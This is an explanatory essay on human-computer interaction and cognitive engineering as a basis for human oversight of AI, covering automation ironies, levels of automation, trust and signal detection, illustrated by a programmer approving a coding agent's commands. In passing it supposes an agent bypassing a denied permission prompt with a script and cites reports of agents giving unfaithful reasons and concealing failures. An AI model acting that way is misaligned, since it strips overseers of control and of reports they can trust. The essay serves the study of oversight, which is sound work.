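# Human-computer interaction and cognitive engineering as a research basis for safe AI systems

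## What the two fields study and what AI safety asks of people

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that people can use well. Cognitive engineering applies what psychologists know about attention, memory and judgement to the design of technical systems, often ones where a mistake can kill, such as aircraft and power plants. Both fields bear on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because many safeguards on AI systems depend on human checks. Companies and legislators have people weigh an AI system's advice, approve its actions, grade its answers or watch it run, and count on them to notice when it goes wrong.

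Suppose a programmer is working with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. The agent can edit files and run commands on her machine. Before each command, it stops and displays a permission prompt, which asks her to allow or deny that one action. By late afternoon she has seen fifty-nine prompts today, all for harmless commands. In the sixtieth, the agent asks to run a command that would delete a folder of what look like temporary files. The folder holds the only copy of a customer's data.

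Her answer protects the customer only if several conditions hold at once. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four: the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power means that "deny" stops the deletion, so she lacks it if the agent can respond to a refusal by running a script that does the same thing without asking. For epistemic access, the prompt has to show which folder is at stake, in a form she can take in within the few seconds she will give it, and she has to know the project well enough to see that the folder matters.

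For Sterz and colleagues, self-control includes the ability to stay focused on a task. In their example, a person oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's attention would drift. They consider this oversight ineffective however willing the person is. Fifty-nine harmless prompts may well make the programmer's attention drift too. Her intentions also conflict, because she is trying both to guard the customer's data and to finish her work by six. Her employer can make this better or worse through deadlines, training and rules about blame. Accountability may make people pay closer attention because they must justify their decisions, but if every refusal requires a written report, they may stop refusing.

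The four conditions come from philosophical analysis and a reading of the psychological literature, so they don't show how often real workplaces meet them. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. Under this account, a programmer who could not have known from the prompt what the command would do is not responsible for the deletion, even though the log records her approval. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes this position with the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", meaning that the person absorbs the blame when the whole system fails.

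### Where the two fields came from

Psychologists began to study people in this position in the 1940s. *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* traces human factors, the parent discipline of cognitive engineering, to the Second World War and the rapid arrival of radar and sonar. The US Navy sponsored a Harvard project to improve the information systems in its ships' combat centres. Until then, psychologists in industry had mostly selected and trained workers to suit the equipment. The foreword to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) states the new principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines". Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report, which he and nine colleagues wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board. It cites a result in which pilots using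 a redesigned altimeter face made thousand-foot errors in reading their height less than a tenth as often.

The report is famous for a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. People, by the standards of 1951, were better at:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
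- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines were better at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- repetitive routine work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- deductive reasoning, including calculation
- doing many things at once

Read literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person. Some critics object that it treats people and machines as interchangeable parts with fixed strengths, when automating one part of a job changes what the person is good and bad at in the rest. Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers the list well out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people on many of the points where Fitts favoured people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted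 throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a description. They argue that engineers do in practice automate what machines do better, and that the list captures this regularity more simply than its rivals.

The defence seems fair, but it concerns only how engineers divide work, not whether a person can do the part left over. Fitts and his colleagues were much more cautious about that in the 1951 report than their list suggests. They doubted that people were suited to most monitoring tasks, and they advised great caution in assuming that a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. They wanted people to have active roles. Anyone who uses the list to give "judgement" to the person and everything else to the AI system is ignoring that warning.

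Two research programmes of the early 1980s gave cognitive engineering its present shape. The psychologist Donald Norman wanted to apply cognitive science to the design of computers, and in 1981 he published an attack on the Unix operating system, whose terse commands he thought were a disaster for casual users. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced the name "cognitive systems engineering" in a 1983 paper because they found Norman's focus on the interface too narrow. They and others were reacting to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators (people who run or supervise a technical system) misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Hollnagel and Woods studied the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines that do a piece of work together, preferably where the work happens. Norman would ask whether the programmer can understand the sixtieth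 prompt, and Hollnagel and Woods would also ask why anyone had arranged the work so that one tired person received sixty such prompts.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how human-computer interaction and the engineering study of operators then developed largely apart, the first concentrating on how people engage with computer technology and the second on cockpits and industrial plants. An AI agent on a programmer's laptop belongs to both fields because it is an office product that puts its user in something like the position of a plant operator.

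### Four jobs that AI safety gives to people

The oldest of these jobs is using advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where an AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The patient's safety depends on the radiologist seeing any bleed the tool misses, and the radiologist also has to be willing to overrule the tool when it flags a healthy brain.

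Approving an agent's actions is a newer task. The programmer does this on a small scale when answering permission prompts. On a larger scale, The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on changes they made with AI assistance. The approver judges an action before it happens, often with much less context than the agent had when it proposed the action.

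People also rate output for training. Developers show raters two answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. If many raters make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, it can shape how the model behaves for every later user.

The last job is monitoring a deployed system, for example watching a dashboard while a fleet of warehouse robots picks goods. This is a form of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. According to a National Academies Press volume, such jobs are hard because operators are needed rarely and at unpredictable times, sometimes with only seconds to act. They must also take in a lot of information quickly when a wrong decision can have very serious consequences.

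### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe all these people as "humans in the loop", which hides a difference that matters for safety. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define this difference by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop when the system cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself and the person can stop or change what it does. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

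If the programmer goes to lunch, an agent that needs her permission waits, and the folder survives. If the interface instead displays each command for ten seconds and then runs it unless she objects, the folder is gone when she comes back. Older scales of automation put "runs if the person approves" and "runs unless the person vetoes" on neighbouring steps, as if the second gave the machine only slightly more authority. Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind, and this example suggests that they are right.

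The classification depends on which process is being considered. The programmer is in the loop for each command but on the loop for the agent's overall plan, which the agent continues to follow unless she interrupts. Baum and Laux also distinguish three times at which a person on the loop can act. Synchronous correction happens while the system runs and can still change the current result. Asynchronous correction, such as a weekly review of logs, comes too late for that result and changes only future behaviour. Anticipatory correction sets limits beforehand and revises them with experience. For instance, nobody can overrule a car's emergency brake in the moment, but a person can adjust how sensitive it is. A rule that forbids the agent to delete anything outside one folder is also anticipatory, and it works equally well on the first command and the sixtieth.

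Their taxonomy covers running systems, so it excludes raters who work before a model's release. Once a system is in use, rating and monitoring are harder to separate. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on its answers. The tutors were both rating the answers and asynchronously monitoring a deployed system.

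Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who reads a risk score and then weighs the case on other grounds could still have done so. A clinician who has spent years with an early-warning system in intensive care may have learned to see danger the way the system's model represents it. She can override any alert, but she would find it hard to notice what the model leaves out.

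None of these positions guarantees human oversight, which is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. Gaube and colleagues define its effectiveness by that reduction. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer is by definition on the loop, and that someone who clicks "approve" without judging anything is not overseeing. The second point is hard to dispute, but the definition seems stricter than practice needs, because a programmer who reads the sixtieth prompt and refuses has prevented a harm from inside the loop. Baum and Laux do allow one person to both run a process and oversee it, but they reasonably worry that someone busy running it lacks the distance to criticise it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation.

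### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theory identifies a mechanism, such as people's tendency to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. From it, a designer knows where to look for problems but not how often they occur. More detailed models can give numbers, but they usually apply to a narrower range of situations. De Winter and Dodou mention one that uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long a car should wait between messages to its driver, and they question whether it would hold outside the laboratory. Any such calculation depends on inputs that somebody still has to measure.

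Controlled experiments give the best evidence about cause. The experimenter randomly assigns people to different designs and plants the wrong outputs, and can therefore count the errors each group missed. The weakness is that the setting differs from real work. For the programmer, the base rate (the share of all reviewed cases that are faulty or dangerous) was one in sixty. An experimenter with an hour per volunteer can seldom wait for errors that rare and usually plants more of them, in a task where mistakes cause no real data loss. Fitts and his colleagues recognized this problem in 1951 and wanted most research on airport lighting done in simulators, with some flight tests to check that the laboratory work measured the right thing.

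Observing people at work can reveal problems that take weeks to appear. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months found their task repetitive and remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, which an hour-long laboratory study could hardly have shown. But Faas and colleagues acknowledge that eight people are too few for statistical tests, and they do not claim that their findings hold in general. Field researchers also rarely know how many errors people missed, because the researchers did not plant the errors themselves.

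Accident investigators can reconstruct, sometimes second by second, how a design, the working conditions that day and a person's decision combined to cause harm. Such a reconstruction is strong evidence that a failure can happen but weak evidence of how often it does, because nobody investigates the times when the programmer reads the prompt and presses "deny". Statistics compiled from many incidents are also limited. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that people report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from, so a table of causes partly depends on who reported the errors and who classified them.

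## Theories of why supervising automation is difficult

Fitts and his colleagues doubted in 1951 that people were suited to watching automatic machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation of why supervising automation is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating most of a job can make the part left to a person harder, and that the problem grows as the automation improves.

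### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. They usually have to monitor the automatic system and, when it isn't working, either take over or call someone who can.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas a beginner's corrections make the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that such skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner. He will also struggle to tell whether the output is swinging because the plant is faulty or because he misjudged a correction.

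An operator who takes over from automation needs to know how the process behaves. People learn this by controlling the process and seeing what happens, and they recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Researchers call this deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task that a machine now does. Even an operator who understands the plant in general may not know what it is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching must act without that preparation, and probably in unusual conditions, because that is when the automation needs help.

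Watching is hard even for someone who will never have to take over. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Finally, a plant's owners install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does. The operator cannot check those decisions by making them again and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

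Her premises are of different kinds, and she supported some much better than others:

| Premise | Kind of claim | Support in the 1983 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Designers leave people the tasks they cannot automate | Empirical | Assertion |
| Skill and knowledge fade without use | Empirical | Assertion; the studies she cited compare beginners with experienced operators, not the same people before and after automation |
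| A person needs time to build up a picture of the current state | Empirical | Her earlier research, and operators' habit of arriving early |
| People cannot watch well for rare events for long | Empirical | Vigilance experiments |
| Takeovers come in abnormal conditions | Follows from the division of work | Needs little data once the machine handles normal conditions |
| A person cannot check in real time what a computer decides faster and from more information | Mostly logical | Reasoning |

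Most of Bainbridge's long-run predictions depend on her claim that skills fade, for which she gave little evidence. Later studies of people working with AI have started to test this claim. Her last premise seems too strong as stated, because people can sometimes check a decision without making it again. The programmer facing her sixtieth permission prompt cannot retrace how her agent chose the command, but she can find out in a minute whether the folder has a backup. The task is impossible only where no such independent check exists.

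Bainbridge's remedies show where her argument applies. She wanted a process to stop automatically if it could do so with little loss. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and if no reliable one is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she suggested some hands-on control in every shift or practice on a simulator. Simulators can't include unknown faults, so this practice should teach general strategies. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The hardest cases are processes that must keep running, like an aircraft in flight. A coding agent can usually wait while its user thinks, but it can also take irreversible actions.

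*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. An agent's user is also its overseer, and the more she delegates, the less she practises the judgement that overseeing requires. The position paper also raises the risk of a feedback loop that process plants did not have. If developers train later agents on users' feedback, careless approvals could influence how those agents behave.

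### What a supervisor does and needs to know

Three other theories help locate the difficulty more precisely. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed supervisory control partly for remote robots, which a person cannot steer directly when signals arrive late. In his strict sense, a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer senses, acts and corrects. Sheridan divided the person's job into planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The programmer does all five in one afternoon. Human oversight covers only monitoring and intervening, but a mistake in teaching, such as a hasty instruction to "clean up the project", may cause a bad deletion.

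Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided situation awareness, or what the person has to know at any moment, into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. At the first level, the programmer sees a command to delete a folder. At the second, she realises that the folder holds customer data, and at the third, she foresees that no copy will remain. A prompt that displays the exact command helps her only with the first level.

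People who have only been watching an automated system are slower and less effective when they have to take over from it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley attributes much of it to lost situation awareness. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises what she called the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, people pay less attention to it and are less able to step in. This closely resembles Bainbridge's irony, but it can happen within an hour to someone whose skills are intact. A good display or a short briefing may restore situation awareness, whereas a lost skill needs practice.

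Dekker and Hollnagel objected in 2004 that "loss of situation awareness" often renames a failure without explaining it. If the crash is the only evidence that a pilot lost situation awareness, that loss cannot explain the crash. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, for example by stopping a simulation and asking people what is going on. This reply works for experiments, but the objection remains a good warning about accident reports, because investigators cannot take that measurement after the accident.

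Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, distinguished three ways operators control their actions. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like steering a car. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. When no rule fits, the operator needs knowledge-based behaviour, which means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. This is slow and can easily go wrong. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, says earlier researchers had often modelled the operator as one more component with predictable performance. Rasmussen instead linked errors to the complexity of the task and the operator's experience, so the same person might be reliable at one task and unreliable at another.

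His scheme helps explain Bainbridge's irony. Automation takes over the routine cases, which operators handled by habit and rule, and leaves them the unfamiliar ones, which require knowledge-based reasoning. But operators used to acquire that knowledge by handling the routine cases. The programmer faces a further difficulty because the sixtieth prompt, which requires thought, looks just like the other fifty-nine. She probably answers it by habit.

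### Stages and levels of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on underwater robots, proposed a ten-level scale to describe how much a machine does. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, and the ten levels apply to the decision stage.

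The programmer's coding agent fits the model as follows:

| Stage | What the agent does | With permission prompts | With prompts switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Searches and reads the project's files | High | High |
| Information analysis | Works out what the files are for and what needs changing | High | High |
| Decision selection | Picks one command | Level 5: runs it if she approves | Level 7: runs it, then informs her |
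| Action implementation | Executes the command | High | High |

Switching off the prompts changes only one of the four ratings. The table also shows why the prompts protect her less than they seem to. The agent chooses what to read and interprets it before prompting her, so if it mistakes customer data for temporary files, she sees what looks like a sensible request to tidy up.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a proposed level of automation by its effects on people's mental workload (the demand of a task relative to the mental capacity a person has for it), situation awareness, skills and complacency. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. The designer might therefore let the coding agent read files freely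 but require approval before it deletes any.

Level 5 describes the programmer's control over each command but not over the agent's overall plan, for which she is only on the loop. It also doesn't reflect how her attention changes between the first prompt and the sixtieth.

### Whether levels describe the work

Hollnagel, Woods, Dekker and the psychologist Gary Klein consider such gaps a sign of a deeper mistake. A scale of levels treats the task as a fixed amount of work and describes how much of it the designer gives to the machine. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that automation changes the task itself. Before the programmer had an agent, she wrote code and ran her own commands. Now she writes instructions, reads proposed commands and tries to remember what the agent has already done. Dividing up her old job would not have revealed these new tasks. The critics therefore want researchers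 to study people and machines together, as a joint cognitive system, and to judge how well the whole system handles unexpected events.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) extends the objection to groups. The standard models pair one person with one machine on a narrow task, but in field studies of hospitals, emergency services and military operations, people moved in and out of each other's roles as circumstances changed. What a person or machine can contribute there depends on who happens to have the information and the time, so a designer cannot determine it from a fixed list of strengths.

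Some of the intended users of levels of automation have found them unhelpful. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a US aviation report on several airlines that gave their pilots strict definitions of levels. The airlines dropped the definitions after some experience, because pilots switch parts of an autoflight system on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. These are anecdotes, but they come from people with a practical reason to want the levels to work. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that levels predict human performance poorly in complex work, but the experiments on which this claim depends have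 mixed results.

People who use levels of automation have several replies to their critics. In his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan responds to the complaint that the 1978 scale gave designers no guidance. He says the scale was intended to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and was never meant to guide design. Parasuraman and colleagues can reply that they did not overlook the critics' main point, since their paper starts from the observation that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it. David Kaber, who helped devise one such scale, makes a more practical defence. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admits that experimental results conflict but finds levels handy, wants finer-grained ones, and is reluctant to discard them before designers have a replacement.

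Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of an alternative does not make a poor predictor a good one. That seems right for prediction, but it isn't an objection to using levels of automation to describe authority. A company deciding what an agent may do still needs terms to distinguish "runs if she approves" from "runs unless she objects". Levels are less useful for deciding whether the programmer can do her part. They also don't address some questions that Jamieson and his co-workers met when planning highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether operators should deal with many automated agents separately or through one that represents them all, and which crew member should communicate with the automation. Anyone who runs a group of AI agents faces similar choices.

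In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to their own field. They use Bainbridge's term "irony" for any solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce, and apply it to the field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. Adding more permission prompts after the lost folder would be an example if the extra prompts made the company's programmers read each one less carefully.

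### Tool or team member

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks designers should treat AI systems as powerful tools with clear controls and displays, rather than as teammates. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that scales of automation levels have misled designers into assuming that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still frames the picture, previews it and decides when to take it. In his view, calling an AI system a "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, and it obscures the fact that people are responsible for what happens.

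The opposing case rests on what coordination requires. Klein, Woods and colleagues argued in 2004 that people who work together must be able to predict one another, show what they are doing and intend to do, and accept redirection. Unlike a hammer, which does nothing until someone swings it, an agent that works by itself for an hour needs these abilities, or the person will have to do all the coordinating. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* similarly predicts that work with AI will become more collaborative and less supervisory, because nobody can plan for every contingency, but it explicitly avoids attributing human-like team qualities to machines.

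Much of this dispute is about words, since both sides want systems whose actions people can see, predict and change. The more serious disagreement is about when the agent should take the initiative. If it decides when something deserves the programmer's attention, her oversight depends on the judgement she is supposed to oversee. But if it never takes the initiative, she has to watch everything, which Bainbridge argues people cannot do for long. A sensible compromise would be to set some stopping points that the agent cannot waive, such as before any deletion, and to let it raise other matters when it detects a problem. Even if the agent did this well, that would be no reason to remove the fixed stopping points.

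### Trust, reliance and the conditions for oversight

Users of an automated system have to decide how far to rely on it. The standard account of this decision is John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the resulting behavior, which also depends on workload, the effort of checking and confidence in one's own ability. Hornbæk, in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, mentions an experiment with a simulated crane in which people's use of automation depended both on how accurate they thought it was and on how easily they could do the task themselves.

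Lee and See want people to rely on automation appropriately, accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust should therefore match what the system can do, which they call calibration. It should also be specific, differing between functions and occasions. After fifty-nine harmless commands, the programmer's high trust in her agent may be well calibrated on average. It would be more useful if she trusted the agent to run tests but not to delete files.

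In Lee and See's account, people base trust on a system's performance, on the process by which it works, and on the purpose its designers gave it. Performance is easy to observe only by using the system, so unjustified distrust can last because a person who avoids the system never sees it succeed. Too much trust can also last if the person stops checking the system's work and misses the errors that would have corrected that trust. Designers cannot use this account to calculate how many of an agent's errors a given person will catch.

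Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight that can bring these theories together: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Loss of situation awareness and misplaced trust both weaken epistemic access, and the vigilance decrement limits self-control. Deskilling reduces epistemic access and can also reduce causal power, because an operator who is out of practice may be unable to bring the plant back to a steady state even when the manual controls work. The condition on intentions is relevant to an automated plant Bainbridge knew of, where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them. By switching to manual, the operators defied their assigned role but kept up the practice they would need for a takeover.

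Sterz and colleagues describe the conditions that must hold when a person oversees a system. Bainbridge's argument implies that these conditions may stop holding, so an employer who checks them when appointing an overseer should check them again later. Explaining the system better will not be enough either. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed twelve articles that mention oversight of automation in safety-critical industries and found that the articles treated oversight as very similar to transparency. Saghafian and colleagues argue that an overseer also needs the authority and ability to step in, reverse a faulty decision and adjust the system. Their sample is small, and they did not search specifically for work on oversight, but the distinction between understanding a system (epistemic access) and being able to change what it does (causal power) does not depend on their review.

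### AI that learns and is hard to inspect

Bainbridge wrote about control systems that followed rules, which somebody could in principle read. In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that her warnings still apply and that AI adds difficulties of its own, which she presents as five ironies. One is that AI is still not very intelligent, in the sense that it copes badly with situations unlike those in its training data, so people must remain ready to compensate for it. The others explain why compensating becomes harder:

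- The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people can understand how it works. If it keeps learning, what they knew about it last month may no longer be true.
- The more capable it is, the less practice people get at making up for its shortcomings.
- The more opaque it is, the less they can identify its limits and biases, which may then bias their own decisions.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for them to tell how far to trust it.

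The second of these is close to Bainbridge's original point, and the first and third affect the process that Lee and See describe. A user can learn from experience which of a stable machine's functions to trust. Her experience is a much poorer guide to a system that changes after an update, or that fails on one file and succeeds on another that looks the same. The irony about communication seems the most distinctive of generative AI, which can accompany a wrong answer with a fluent explanation of why it is right, as a faulty gauge in a power plant could not. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which AI agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, as well as reports that concealed failures. An overseer who reads an agent's account of itself may therefore mistakenly feel better informed.

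Progress in AI could weaken Endsley's first irony more than the others. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* notes that general-purpose models can sometimes handle tasks they were not trained on, and suggests that this could help with unforeseen events. If AI systems became better than people in unfamiliar situations too, people would have to handle fewer hard cases, and there would be less reason to keep a human ready to take over. However, Bainbridge's problem of checking a machine that makes better decisions than its monitor would get worse, and it would matter most for errors that the system could not detect in itself. People would then have to rely on evidence they can use without reasoning as well as the system, such as tests, backups and independent records of what it did.

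## Calculating detection and workload

Unlike Lee and See's account of trust, signal detection theory lets us calculate how many errors a person will miss, if someone has measured how well that person tells dangerous cases from harmless ones. Statisticians and psychologists developed the theory in the early 1950s, and it applies wherever people must answer yes or no on imperfect evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of judging from a mammogram whether a possible tumour is malignant. Responding to a permission prompt also requires a yes-or-no judgement on imperfect evidence.

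### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose the programmer could rate on a scale how dangerous each of the agent's proposed actions looks. Dangerous actions would get higher ratings on average than harmless ones, but the ratings would overlap, since a harmless command can look alarming and a command that destroys a customer's data can look like routine cleanup. She therefore has to choose a point on the scale, called her criterion, above which she presses "deny".

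Her answer can have four outcomes. Denying a dangerous action is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Denying a harmless action is a false alarm, and approving it is a "correct rejection", because she has correctly rejected the idea that it is dangerous.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that her impressions of harmless and of dangerous actions each follow a bell curve, and that both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, dangerous and harmless actions look the same to her. Researchers calculate sensitivity and the criterion, c, from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

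d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Someone who stops 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of harmless ones has z-values of 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0, a neutral criterion halfway between the peaks. Someone who stops 37% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones also has a d′ of 2, but c is 1.33. Both distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones equally well, but the second needs more evidence before pressing "deny".

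Which criterion is best depends on how common danger is and on what each mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula:

β* = (1 − P) / P × (V_CR − V_FA) / (V_hit − V_miss)

P is the base rate of dangerous actions, and each V is the value of one of the four outcomes. The last fraction is therefore the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. β* is a likelihood ratio, so the programmer should deny an action when what she sees is at least β* times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one.

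### One dangerous action in a thousand

If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks an agent that proposes one dangerous action in every 1,000, a neutral criterion gives her an 84% chance of catching the dangerous action, but she also stops about 159 of the 999 harmless ones. Only about one in 190 of her refusals is justified, and few employers would accept that for long. If she shifts her criterion so that she stops only 1% of harmless actions, the false alarms fall to about ten, but her chance of catching the dangerous action falls to about 37%.

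The formula shows when each of these criteria would be the best one:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions stopped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.7% | 0.004 |
| 70 times as high | 37% | 10 |
| 1,000 times as high | 84% | 159 |
| 10,000 times as high | 98% | 560 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should deny an action only when the evidence favours danger by at least 999 to 1, so she approves almost everything. Even when a miss is seventy times as bad as a false denial, she should approve about 99% of actions. In both cases, she approves so often because the agent is usually right and her own impression is too weak to outweigh that, not because she is lazy or inattentive.

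The right criterion depends heavily on whose losses go into the calculation. If a needless refusal wastes two minutes, a criterion that stops 1% of harmless actions implies that the customer's folder is worth about two hours and twenty minutes of work, which is surely less than it is worth to the customer. The programmer loses the two minutes but the customer loses the data, so a criterion that suits the programmer may be much too lax for the customer.

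A high approval rate therefore does not prove carelessness. A reviewer who reads every prompt and stops 1% of harmless actions approves 99% of all actions. An auditor who sees only the approval rate cannot distinguish this reviewer, who catches 37% of dangerous actions, from one who reads nothing, denies 1% of actions at random and catches only 1% of dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because someone who approves everything scores 99.9% and the reviewer with a neutral criterion scores only 84%.

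To tell the reviewers apart, the auditor needs to know how they respond to dangerous actions. At this base rate, the auditor would need about 20,000 actions to find twenty dangerous ones. The auditor can plant some, but if the reviewers notice that dangerous actions have become more common, they have good reason to deny more actions. The test will then overstate how many dangerous actions they catch on an ordinary day.

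By the same arithmetic, a version of Bainbridge's irony can arise even when nobody gets bored or loses a skill. Suppose the developer improves the agent until only one action in 10,000 is dangerous. If a miss is still seventy times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer using the best criterion now catches 7% of dangerous actions, down from 37%. The customer is still better off, because uncaught dangerous actions fall from about six in 10,000 to about one. However, nearly all of that safety now comes from the agent rather than the reviewer.

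Moving the criterion reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. With a d′ of 3, the reviewer would catch 75% of dangerous actions while stopping only 1% of harmless ones. A prompt that showed the programmer whether the folder had a backup might have this effect. If the prompt instead repeats the agent's mistake about what the folder holds, her sensitivity is close to zero, and no criterion will help her tell dangerous actions from harmless ones.

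Real people may also put the criterion in the wrong place. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which they do this because they misjudge the base rate, the costs and benefits, or how similar the two kinds of case are. The base rate is especially hard to learn from experience. Even if one command in twenty were dangerous, the programmer would have about a 5% chance of seeing fifty-nine harmless ones in a row, so her quiet afternoon is weak evidence that the true rate is near one in 1,000.

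All these figures assume a d′ of 2, a value chosen for illustration. Real values have to come from experiments with people who approve agents' actions. The results for very strict criteria also depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where the assumed shape is least reliable.

### Signal detection in human oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a way to understand what makes overseers good or bad at detecting an AI system's errors. It separates an overseer's sensitivity from her response bias, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives, and discusses how the task, the system and the person may affect each. Overseers who miss errors because they can't see them need better information or training, but better displays won't help much if overseers see errors and keep quiet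 because every refusal requires a written report.

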